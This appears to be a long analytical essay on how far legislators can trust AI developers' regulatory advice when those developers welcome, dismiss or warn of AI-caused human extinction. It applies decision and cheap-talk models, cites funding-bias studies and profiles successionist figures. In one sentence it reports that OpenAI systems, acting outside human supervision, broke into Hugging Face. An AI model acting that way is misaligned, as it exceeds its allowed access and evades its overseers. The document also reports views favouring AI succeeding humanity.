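# Whether AI developers who welcome or dismiss human extinction should be trusted on regulation

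## The question and the three kinds of developer it concerns

Governments that write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) take advice from the people who build it. Those people disagree about the risk that advanced AI will cause human extinction. Some consider it substantial, others consider it negligible, and a few would accept or even welcome AI replacing humanity. Governments also disagree about the risk. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) describes a week in September 2026 in which employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI companies, urged a slowdown, members of Congress proposed new rules, and the European Commission called for global ones. That same week, President Donald Trump told reporters he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction.

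Suppose a legislator has to vote on a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful AI systems to outside testing before release. Three developers advise her. One regards AI as humanity's rightful successor and tells her to vote no. Another thinks extinction by AI is a fantasy and also tells her to vote no. The third runs a company that builds such systems, tells her they could kill everyone, and asks her to vote yes. She can't quickly check their claims about the technology, but she knows what each of them thinks about extinction. The question is how much that should raise or lower the weight she gives their advice.

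### Successionists, dismissers and warners

A successionist believes that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and reward), told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is "inevitable" and that "we should be proud" of it. Only the remark about pride makes him a successionist, since many people who dread succession also expect it. He is also a developer in the commercial sense. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* introduces him as co-founder of an AI company, Oak Lab.

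Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the word "successionism" hides a larger group, who also want something to supplant biological humanity but want the successors to be transformed people, with minds merged with machines or uploaded to them. Sutton's own phrase covers both groups, because he speaks of succession to AI or to "augmented humans". The distinction matters less to the legislator than whether an adviser of either kind would count the end of the human species as a loss, which she could ask them. People who would not are probably rare. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, also thinks they are few, but places them in "stations of great influence".

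A dismisser believes that extinction risk from AI is negligible or not worth policy attention. The best-known example among developers is Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, who has long rejected the idea that AI threatens human existence.

A warner believes the risk is substantial and says so publicly. According to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 10 to 25 per cent. His company is still building the technology.

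The warners' common text is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing the danger of human extinction by AI should be "a global priority", alongside work on threats such as pandemics and nuclear war. They include Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two co-founders of Elon Musk's company xAI, and a US congressman, Ted Lieu. Goudarzi (2023) put the total at more than 350. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that leaders from Meta had not signed, but not signing is weak evidence of what a person believes.

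Goudarzi also quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused the "AI bros" of pointing at a monster to distract the public from what their companies were already doing, such as taking data and wasting energy. Her complaint shows that someone can reject talk of extinction and still want AI companies held to account.

None of these views is the policy of a major AI company. Nothing public up to early December 2026 shows such a company advocating human extinction, and the successionist statements on record come from founders, researchers and employees speaking for themselves. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) recounts that Musk, a founder, posted in October 2026 that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the main system, so many readers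 took him to mean that machines should replace people. The post is compatible with that reading but does not quite state it, and it is not company policy.

A report about Anthropic comes closer to the company level, but it concerns handover, in which humans choose to give AI systems authority over major social decisions, and which could leave every human alive. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. In a post quoted at length in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026),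 Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will to AI. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) also notes that Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had spoken against any such handover.

OpenAI explicitly separates staff views from company positions in at least one place. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) opened the blog of its Strategic Futures team with a notice that posts there give their authors' views, not the organisation's.

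### What trusting a company on regulation can mean

A legislator who asks whether to trust a company on regulation may be asking whether to believe its factual reports, follow its recommendations, or rely on its promise to police itself. The answers can differ for the same company.

Factual reports concern what the systems can do and how they behave. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk assessment. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the company rated as low the risk that its models would go astray and exploit a powerful organisation's systems, and the risk that AI-run research would lead to catastrophe. It added that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Such claims are true or false whatever their author hopes for the future, and an outsider with enough access could test many of them. A successionist who ran the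 tests honestly would get the same results as a warner.

A few weeks after the August assessment, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making AI systems do what their builders intend) at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said that current models pose low risk and that his worry is superintelligence, which does not exist yet. His estimate and the assessment's "low" could both be accurate, because they are about different systems at different times. A legislator who compared only "low" and "more than 10%" might conclude that someone was lying to her.

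Recommendations mix facts with values. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief researcher, Jakub Pachocki, have called for an international body that could slow the development of the most advanced AI if needed. Whether such a body would be worthwhile depends on how bad the outcomes it might prevent would be and how much delay is tolerable to prevent them, which no inspection of OpenAI's models could settle. A listener who follows the recommendation accepts OpenAI's judgement of those things along with its facts. She could instead accept only the facts and make the judgement herself, and she should do so if she suspects that an adviser's values are far from her own.

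A company that promises to police itself is making a claim about how it will act under pressures that nobody can fully foresee. Anthropic once pledged to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks, but it removed the pledge in 2026. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, it argued that if it stopped alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and everyone would be less safe. Even if that argument is sound, it shows that a company may make a voluntary pledge in good faith and also drop it in good faith once competitors catch up. So believing that a developer who warns of extinction is sincere is not enough reason to rely on his company's restraint.

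### When a rule is worth having

To see where the advisers disagree, it helps to write down what a rule would have to achieve. Count only its effect on extinction risk for the moment. The rule is then worth having if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of extinction without the rule, r is the share of that risk which the rule removes, L is the loss if extinction happens, and C is the cost of the rule, including any benefits of AI that it delays or prevents. L and C have to be in the same units, but the choice of unit makes no difference, since only their ratio affects the answer.

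Let L be 1,000 and C be 5. An adviser who thinks that p is 10% and that the bill would remove 20% of the risk gets 0.10 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 20, which is four times the cost. The table compares that result with those of three advisers who each change one number.

| Adviser | p | r | L | Benefit (p × r × L) | Verdict at C = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warner who thinks the bill would work | 10% | 20% | 1,000 | 20 | Support |
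| Dismisser | 0.01% | 20% | 1,000 | 0.02 | Oppose |
| Successionist | any | 20% | 0 | 0 | Oppose |
| Warner who thinks the bill would barely work | 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 1 | Oppose |

Three of the four tell the legislator to vote no, each for a different reason. The dismisser thinks extinction is less likely than the supporter does. The successionist may agree with the supporter on every fact but see no reason to prevent extinction. The sceptical warner fears extinction as much as the supporter does but thinks this particular bill would do little to prevent it, perhaps because the bill doesn't cover the most dangerous work or doesn't apply abroad. A no vote on a safety bill is therefore poor evidence by itself of what the voter thinks about extinction.

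Cost can also decide the matter. If C rises to 25, it exceeds the supporter's own benefit of 20. Trump's stated worry in September 2026 was partly about cost. He told reporters that the United States would be "in a very bad position" if it failed to win in AI, which amounts to saying that rules that slow American companies have a high cost.

With the other numbers held at the supporter's values, the bill breaks even when p is 2.5%, when r is 5%, or when L is 250. The dismisser in the table would have to raise his probability 250-fold to support the bill. But this depends heavily on L. Setting L at 1,000 and C at 5 makes everyone's death only 200 times as bad as the cost of one regulation, and many people would put the ratio far higher. If L is 1,000,000, the dismisser's 0.01% yields a benefit of 20, and he too should support the bill. To keep opposing it, he has to argue that the true probability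 is far smaller than 0.01%, that the bill would not work, or that nobody should make policy by multiplying tiny guessed probabilities by enormous losses. The last is a respectable objection to the method, but it doesn't provide an estimate of the risk.

The successionist's L of zero is also a limiting case. Sutton told Patel that any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", so he would presumably count a violent end to humanity as a loss, even if he would not count a gradual and willing one. An adviser with that view might assign an L of 100 to the outcome the bill is meant to prevent. His benefit would then be 2, which is still less than 5, but evidence about p or r could change his mind, which it could not do if his L were exactly zero.

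The kinds of trust also differ in how they involve these four quantities. A company's factual reports bear mainly on p and r. Its recommendation depends on the whole inequality, including the company's own values for L and C. Its promise to police itself amounts to a claim that p is low without any law, and if the legislator believes it, she will see less value in the bill. The 2023 statement concerns p and L but leaves out r and C, so two signatories could disagree about every bill before a parliament without either contradicting what they signed.

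All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured p. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement. Hinton was judging an estimate when he told the BBC, as Constantin relates, that one-in-ten odds of human extinction by AI in the next ten years were "not unreasonable". Hussein Abbass, a professor of computing at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that such percentages are "absolutely unscientific". Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, whereas Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent is for things going very badly, which could include outcomes that people survive. Although the inequality does not give the legislator a value for p, it can help her find out which quantity she and an adviser disagree about.

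It also leaves out the many reasons for a rule other than extinction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who takes extinction risk seriously, told AFP that he thinks human misuse, such as an AI-enabled terrorist attack, is the higher risk over the next year or two. In July 2026 OpenAI's systems, operating outside human supervision, broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models. Other critics point to job losses and to machines that discriminate against minorities. If outside testing prevented harms like these worth 6 in the units above, the bill's benefits would exceed its cost of 5 even with the extinction term at zero, and both the dismisser and the successionist would have a reason to vote for it.

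## How a speaker's aims and interests should change what a listener believes

The legislator cannot measure p herself, so most of what she believes about it will come from people with a stake in her vote. If she ignores them all, she loses what they know, but if she takes them at their word, her estimate will reflect their aims as well as their knowledge. She can partly calculate how much to discount a particular speaker's claims.

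### Weighing an interested speaker's word

Suppose a listener thinks the risk is equally likely to be low or high, and a developer who would have to pay for the testing tells her it is low. How much she should change her mind depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the developer would say this if the risk were low, divided by the probability that the developer would say it if the risk were high. If those probabilities are 95% and 80%, the ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Her odds go from 1 to 1 to 1.19 to 1, so she should now think there is about a 54% chance that the risk is low. An independent researcher might call the risk low 90% of the time if it were low but only 30% of the time if it were high. The ratio is then 3, and she should think there is a 75% chance that the risk is low.

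| Speaker | Says "low" if risk is low | Says "low" if risk is high | Chance that risk is low, after "low" | Chance that risk is high, after "high" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interested developer | 95% | 80% | 54% | 80% |
| Independent researcher | 90% | 30% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Speaker who says "low" regardless | 100% | 100% | 50% | never says it |

When the risk is low, the developer is right slightly more often than the researcher, so a legislator who remembered only the developer's successes would trust the wrong person. The developer's reassurance is weak evidence because he would probably have given it even if the risk were high, and he needn't be lying when he gives it. *Experts* (Goldman 2001), a philosopher's study of how laypeople can choose between rival experts, uses the same quotient for testimony and points out that an interest can distort an opinion the expert sincerely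 holds.

The last column concerns statements against interest, which are more credible because making them hurts the speaker. The developer would call the risk high 20% of the time if it were high and only 5% of the time if it were low, a ratio of 4. His warning changes her belief much more than his reassurance did, though in this example less than a warning from the researcher, whose ratio is 7. An admission against interest is stronger evidence than an independent opinion only if the speaker almost never makes such admissions falsely. If the developer called a low risk high just 1% of the time, his ratio would be 20.

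The listener also has to identify the speaker's interest correctly. A testing law might cost a large company little and drive its smaller rivals out of business. That would be regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. That company would be serving its own interest by calling for the law, and it would be surprising if it opposed it. The same company could gain from one bill and lose from another before the same committee.

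Nobody knows these percentages for any actual developer, but a listener can still ask what the developer would tell her if the risk were high. If he would say exactly the same thing, his ratio is 1 and his statement shouldn't change her estimate of the risk.

### What survives when talk is cheap

The table treats the speakers' habits as fixed, but a developer chooses his words knowing that the listener will discount them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out what information a speaker can still convey when his statements carry no direct penalty and the listener cannot verify them.

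Let s be how strict the rules should be, given the facts, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 1 (the strictest possible), with every value equally likely. The developer knows s and the legislator doesn't. The legislator chooses a strictness y, and her loss is (y − s)², so large errors are disproportionately bad for her. The developer would like rules that are laxer by an amount b, so his loss is (y − (s − b))². Dean (2017) solves this case, with a speaker whose bias is downward, in the lecture notes *Cheap Talk*.

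He can't just tell her s. If she believed his number, he would take b off it. If she added b back, he would take off more, and no exact figure would keep its meaning. Vaguer statements can keep theirs. Suppose he says "strict" whenever s is above some point t and "light" otherwise. On hearing "light" she knows only that s lies between 0 and t, so she picks the middle, t/2. On hearing "strict" she picks (1 + t)/2. He will stick to this only if he is indifferent between the two words when s is exactly t, which means that the rule he would like, t − b, must lie halfway between her two choices:

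t − b = (1 + 2t)/4, and so t = 1/2 + 2b

With b = 0.1, the split falls at 0.7, and she chooses 0.35 if he says "light" and 0.85 if he says "strict". Suppose s is 0.75 and he would like 0.65. For him, 0.35 is too lax by 0.30, while 0.85 is too strict by only 0.20. He therefore truthfully says "strict", because he too would suffer from rules that were far too weak.

The developer can convey finer distinctions only if his bias is smaller. In Dean's derivation, each interval is narrower than the one below it by 4b, so N different messages fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Three messages fit only if b is below about 0.083, so b = 0.1 allows only two. At b = 0.25 the split reaches 1, so the developer never says "strict" and the listener learns nothing from him. The same is true for any larger bias.

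Of the two surviving messages, "strict" confines s to the top 0.3 of the scale and moves her best guess from 0.5 to 0.85. "Light" leaves 0.7 of the scale open and moves her guess only to 0.35. A call for stricter rules from someone biased toward laxity therefore moves her more than twice as far as a call for lighter rules, and leaves her with less doubt. This asymmetry follows from what the speaker wants, whereas in the earlier table it was built into the percentages.

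Even this speaker, whose bias is a tenth of the whole scale, is well worth hearing. With no advice the listener would choose 0.5, and her average loss would be 1/12, or 0.083. His two messages reduce that loss by nearly two thirds, to 0.031. That is the best case, however. Dean notes that another outcome is always possible, in which the speaker talks at random and the listener ignores him. Crawford and Sobel's more general finding, that the listener gains as her preferences and the speaker's grow more alike, also assumes that the two settle on the most informative arrangement available. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such arrangements exist, and the theorem stands.

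All of this depends on the developer wanting stricter rules as s rises. A person who wants no rules whatever the facts, like the speaker in the table's last row, will always use the word that brings the laxest response. The listener therefore learns nothing about s from what he says, however little they otherwise disagree. A rare exception occurs when two responses suit him equally well, because he then has no reason to mislead her. If he ever asked for strict rules, she would have to conclude that she had misread his aims.

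Successionists can be of either kind. In the earlier example, someone voting on the bill who sets L at 1,000 and C at 5 wants it whenever p × r exceeds 0.5%. An adviser who sets L at 100, with the same C, wants it only above 5%. If he tells her to vote yes, p × r is at least ten times what she needs, so his support would be very strong evidence. His opposition is weak evidence, because p × r could be anywhere below 5%, including 2%, at which she should vote yes. If his L were exactly zero, his opposition would be no evidence about the risk.

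*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* compares the cheap-talk model with an older rival approach from Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie.

When a claim can be proved, a listener can learn a good deal from a biased speaker's silence. If a developer can either show authentic test results or withhold them, he will show them when they are good. The listener will therefore take silence as a sign of below-average results, which gives developers with average results a reason to show theirs too. The same reasoning then applies to developers with progressively worse results, until only those with the worst stay silent.

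### Several speakers with opposed biases

Suppose a second adviser, who wants rules 0.1 stricter than the facts warrant, also reports to her, separately from the first. One stable arrangement is for the lax-leaning adviser to say "strict" only when s is above 0.8 and for the strict-leaning one to say "light" only when s is below 0.2. When each argues for his own side, she learns that s is between 0.2 and 0.8 and picks 0.5. If either argues against his own side, she learns that s is in the top or bottom fifth of the scale, depending on which adviser it was. Her average loss falls from 0.031 to 0.019.

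In *A model of expertise*, Vijay Krishna and John Morgan modeled a decision maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn. They showed that the experts never reveal everything they know, and that consulting both is never worthwhile when they are biased in the same direction but always helps when their biases are opposed. A legislator who hears a successionist and then a dismisser, both against the bill, may learn no more than the less biased one could have told her alone, and even less if they drew on the same sources.

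Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that a listener can learn more from biased speakers when the decision has several dimensions. Suppose the bill deals with both testing and protection against theft of the models. One developer wants lax testing but shares the listener's aims on theft, and another wants weak theft rules but shares her aims on testing. She can ask each about the subject on which he shares her aims and, in the model, learn the whole truth, however large their biases are. This works only if the biases point in different directions and she knows what those directions are. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* describes settings in which adding speakers leaves the listener worse off, because speakers reveal less when there are more of them.

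### Money and values

These models represent a speaker's bias as a number, b, whether it comes from share options or from a philosophy. The source still matters to the legislator, because the two kinds of bias tend to affect different parts of the inequality.

A developer with money at stake normally still wants to live, so his L is probably about as large as the listener's, and his financial interest tempts him mainly to understate p or overstate C. If a successionist with no money at stake reports p honestly, the listener can keep his p and substitute her own L. That substitution doesn't help when financial interest has biased the estimate of p. In practice, values can bias factual estimates too. Someone who thinks that AI is humanity's rightful heir may find it easy to believe that resistance is futile, which is a claim about r.

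A financial interest is usually easier to discover than a moral outlook, which appears in no financial filing. A person can also sell his shares, while his moral outlook may last a lifetime. Goldman says that an expert's interests are often among the easier things for a novice to learn about him. He worries more about a bias shared by a whole field, which asking another member would not expose. For example, members might habitually overstate their evidence to protect their funding. AI development may well have such a bias, since people who think the technology monstrous presumably seldom choose to build it.

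### Evidence that money shifts conclusions

Most of the measurements come from medicine. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews published from 1980 to 1995. Two trained assessors graded the reviews' quality without knowing who had written them or what hypotheses the study was testing. Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, and authors with tobacco-industry affiliations had written 29 of those. After accounting for quality, peer review, topic and year, affiliation was the only factor associated with a review's conclusion. The odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88 times as high for affiliated authors, with a 95% confidence interval from 16 to 477. The interval is wide because hardly any affiliated authors concluded that passive smoking is harmful.

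BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* adds that those 29 reviews were 94% of all the reviews by affiliated authors. That implies 31 affiliated reviews in total, and that 10 of the other 75 reviews, or 13%, also found no harm. Passive smoking is in fact harmful, so affiliated authors wrongly denied harm 94% of the time. Even if they would always have denied it had passive smoking been harmless, the likelihood ratio for their denials would be only 31/29, or 1.07. That would raise a listener's belief that passive smoking is harmless from 50% to 52%. The same calculation for unaffiliated authors gives a maximum ratio of 7.5, which would raise it to 88%. These estimates are rough because the reviews covered different diseases, but it is hard to see any adjustment that would make the affiliated reviews useful as testimony.

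Drug research shows a smaller effect. Goldman cites a 1999 study of new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Lundh and colleagues took a much broader sample in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review of 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that those papers covered more than 8,000 trials. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, from 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, from 29 papers). At the second ratio, if 60 in 100 independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about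 80 in 100 sponsored ones would. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

The usual checks for bad method did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well on most of them and better on blinding, which keeps patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found a similar gap in animal research on these cholesterol drugs. Industry studies found smaller benefits, yet 18 of 19 reached conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of 28 studies without industry money. This difference in conclusions could be due to chance. Industry studies may have found smaller benefits partly because a company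 about to pay for human trials wants to know whether its drug works. An AI company has a similar reason to want accurate tests of whether its own systems will misbehave, though less reason to publish them.

The influence of funding also varies in degree. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of industry-sponsored trials with mixed funding.

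The tobacco effect may have been so much larger because reviews leave more room for bias than trials do. A trial has a protocol and a count of patients who recovered, whereas a reviewer decides which studies to believe. Tobacco companies also had their whole business at stake. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found that 3 of 4 reviews paid for by the artificial-sweetener industry had results favourable to sweeteners, against 1 of 23 reviews without industry sponsors. This fits the first explanation, but four sponsored reviews are thin support. A forecast of human extinction resembles a review more than a trial, because it consists largely of judgement and has no agreed protocol. If medicine is any guide, interests could have a large effect on it.

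These are correlations, and a sponsor may hire people who already agree with it. The European Environment Agency, in a chapter on the tobacco industry, describes a strategy of funding supportive research, suppressing and criticising the rest, and taking the industry's interpretation straight to policymakers. Every scientist in such an arrangement could be sincere. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* documents influence on a single text, a tobacco-funded review of sudden infant death. Whether the money changed the author's mind or went to someone who already agreed matters little to a listener deciding how much weight to give a conclusion, because the likelihood ratio is low either way. The difference matters more for assigning blame. None of these studies measured how an author's moral outlook affects his conclusions, so only the models support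 discounting a conclusion because of the author's values.

### Whether the discount is an ad hominem

A developer whose advice is discounted may object that this is ad hominem, answering an argument by pointing to the person who makes it. Whether he is right depends on whether he has given the listener an argument she can check or asked her to take his word. Suppose he argues that a bill will miss some dangerous models because it covers only those above a certain size, and smaller ones can be just as dangerous. She can read the bill and ask engineers with no stake in it about small models. If the argument holds up, it does so even when it comes from someone who looks forward to human extinction. But if he tells her that he has seen his company's internal tests and there is nothing to worry about, she has only his word, so what she knows about him should affect how much she trusts it.

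The philosopher Douglas Walton called a personal attack circumstantial when the critic points to a clash between what a person argues and how he lives. The stock example is a parent who smokes and tells a child not to. The child can fairly doubt the parent's sincerity but has learned nothing about whether smoking is harmful. Walton thought such attacks can raise a legitimate question about credibility, but become fallacious when the critic treats that question as a refutation. Critics make this kind of attack when they say that a developer who warns about AI cannot mean it because he is still building it. The charge bears on his sincerity but not on whether his reasons for the warning are sound.

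Law (1993), in *Environmental Tobacco Smoke and Mortality*, reviewed a book that argued that passive smoking poses no hazard. Law called it misleading that the book did not disclose its author's consultancy for the tobacco industry. Knowing about the consultancy gave readers a reason not to take the book on trust, but Law also addressed the argument itself by examining its basis. Iso, Matsuo and colleagues (2018), in *New Policy of the Journal of Epidemiology*, went further and announced that their journal would no longer consider any research funded by the tobacco industry. They based the policy on their association's duty to prevent deaths from tobacco, which is a reason to refuse a paper even if it is correct. They did not infer that all such research was false, which would have been a fallacy.

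Much of what developers tell legislators mixes the two kinds of claim. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts are in a position to judge it and exoteric if a layperson can, and he expects a good part of any expert's argument to be esoteric. The legislator can go through an argument premise by premise, check what she can, and apply the discount only to what is left. For the remainder, Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose between two experts:

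- The arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's. Even if she can't judge the premises, she may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman warns that a coached witness can look better informed than he is.
- Agreement from other experts. It adds weight only if they are more likely to concur when the view is true than when it is false, which a guru's blind followers are not.
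- Appraisals by third parties, including formal credentials. A doctorate in machine learning certifies that someone can build these systems, but it says much less about forecasting what they will do to humanity.
- Evidence of interests and biases. If one expert has a clear bias and the other has none that she can find, and she has nothing else to go on, she is justified in trusting the unbiased one more.
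- Past track records, which Goldman thinks may be her best evidence. A layperson today can't verify a prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone standing in the right place on the day can, and a forecaster who keeps being right earns trust.

Track records are of little use for judging forecasts of human extinction. No forecaster can build up a record of predicting it correctly, and someone who put the risk at 10% would expect us to still be here, as would someone who put it at 0.01%. A listener would have to look at how the experts had done on nearer questions, such as when AI systems would gain particular abilities or whether they would evade their overseers, and then assume that skill at those questions carries over to extinction.

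Some philosophers doubt that any of this helps a novice much. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman and his successors, agrees that laypeople have little hope of settling the disputed question themselves, but argues that assessing the experts won't reliably lead them to a better-justified judgement either. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, asks why anyone should count an expert's judgement as evidence at all. These doubts have some force here. The informal logician Mark Battersby suggests asking of any source whether its field is reliable, whether its experts agree, whether the claim has passed peer review and whether evidence supports it. Extinction forecasting does poorly on the first two, whoever the speaker is. But a legislator has to vote, and abstaining has consequences too. Even if she cannot tell which expert is right,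 she can avoid giving a speaker who scores 1.19 as much weight as one who scores 3.

### Whether the discount punishes candour

A more practical objection is that if legislators trust people less for admitting to successionist views, other successionists will keep quiet about theirs. Honest people would lose influence, and legislators would lose the information they were using.

A successionist who would say "low risk" regardless of the facts has an incentive to hide this. Suppose one adviser in five is like him, the other four behave like the independent researcher, and none of them reveals which kind he is. The listener would then hear "low risk" with probability 0.92 if the risk is low and 0.44 if it is high, so hearing it raises her confidence that the risk is low from 50% to about 68%. She would have stayed at 50% if the successionist had revealed that he would say it regardless, so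 his silence gains him about 18 percentage points. The honest researchers persuade her less as a result, because their word would have raised her confidence to 75% if she could have told them apart from him.

Giving up the discount would not help her. She would then move to 75% on the word of someone she knew to be worthless as a witness, and successionists would have no need to hide their views because they could mislead her just as well after admitting them. She can instead keep the penalty narrow, applying it to the recommendation and to claims she has to take on trust. It should not keep the person out of the hearing room or count against arguments she can check. She should also give some credit for candour. Someone who admits to an unpopular view to his own disadvantage has given her a reason to think he doesn't shade everything he says to suit his audience, and if he then tells her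 that p is high, his indifference to the outcome is no reason to doubt him.

A legislator can ask every adviser whether he would count the end of the human species as a loss, so that the candid aren't the only ones on record. Advisers would still have a reason to hide their aims, because she can't verify their answers and a false one carries no penalty. What an adviser said before he had any reason to court a legislator is better evidence of his aims, and he can't take it back. He also gains less by hiding what he wants if her decision depends less on claims she can't verify, whoever makes them.

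## Developers who welcome or accept replacement by AI

Successionists have talked publicly about the end of humanity for decades, mostly to audiences that did not include legislators. Their statements need careful sorting, because people who predict that AI will replace humanity, people who accept the prospect, and people who advocate it use much the same words.

### Moravec, Page, Sutton and Faggella

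The view is older than today's AI companies. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was its best-known advocate in the late 1980s, when he published *Mind Children* (1988). Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as writing that human genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing machines that will take over. He looked forward to a post-biological world in which these "children of our minds" would flourish.

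Larry Page's views have reached the public only through other people. Page, a co-founder of Google, was running the company when he argued about AI with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, described the argument in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). In a passage quoted in Torres's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), Page held that digital life was a desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome was "almost certain to be good" if people let digital minds be free. Tegmark and Musk both say Page called Musk a "speciesist" for siding with humans. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* includes a report that Page also called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "sentimental nonsense".

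Extracts on Slashdot from an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price date the conversation to 2017. Landymore's report on the same essay, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, gives 2015, as does Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The discrepancy probably arose because Tegmark's book came out in 2017, and 2015 is the better date.

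Neither witness was neutral. Musk was arguing the other side and soon helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google, and Tegmark campaigns on extinction risk. The remark about digital minds predicts a good outcome, which could still include humans. The charge of speciesism, which both witnesses report, goes further because it treats a preference for humans as a prejudice.

In 2015, Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, asked an audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills everyone. According to Jacobin, he then asked whether it would be "so bad" that humans were not the final form of intelligent life. The outline in *Creating Human-level AI*, probably the slides for that talk, ends with "Sharing power", which Sutton called the hard problem.

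According to a Stanford University biography, he helped found DeepMind Alberta, a Google research lab, in 2017 and worked there until it closed in 2023. In July 2023 he said in another talk that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told Jacobin that biological extinction was beside the point because human understanding and consciousness could continue "without meat humans".

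In 2025, Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton answered that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, and that if humans were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". He did not claim that humans are holding the universe back. He also doesn't seem to regard AI as foreign to humanity, and in the University of Alberta's *Unexpected insights from an AI rock star* he called it "the natural continuation of what humans are". Someone who believes that can truthfully say he wants humanity to continue while expecting no living human to be part of it.

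Daniel Faggella is the most open advocate of the four, though he is a market researcher and entrepreneur who doesn't build frontier systems. He holds that the purpose of advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, and in September 2025 he hosted an invitation-only symposium of that name at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox, he told the audience that it would be silly to try to preserve the human species as it is, and received loud applause. A machine that killed everyone and then pursued something pointless forever would not meet his standard of "worthy".

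### Altman's merge and Musk's bootloader

Sam Altman was co-chairman of OpenAI and president of the start-up investor Y Combinator when he published a short essay, *The Merge*, in 2017. He guessed that humans would either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or merge successfully with their machines. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both wanted to be dominant would come into conflict. He doubted that anyone could stop the process, and ended by asking for worldwide coordination.

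Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist" because of this essay, and Torres reads it the same way. On this reading, humans and superintelligent AI would fight over dominance, so they must become one team. The AI can't become biological, so the humans must become digital. Digital people would be a different species, so *Homo sapiens* would be extinct in Altman's best case.

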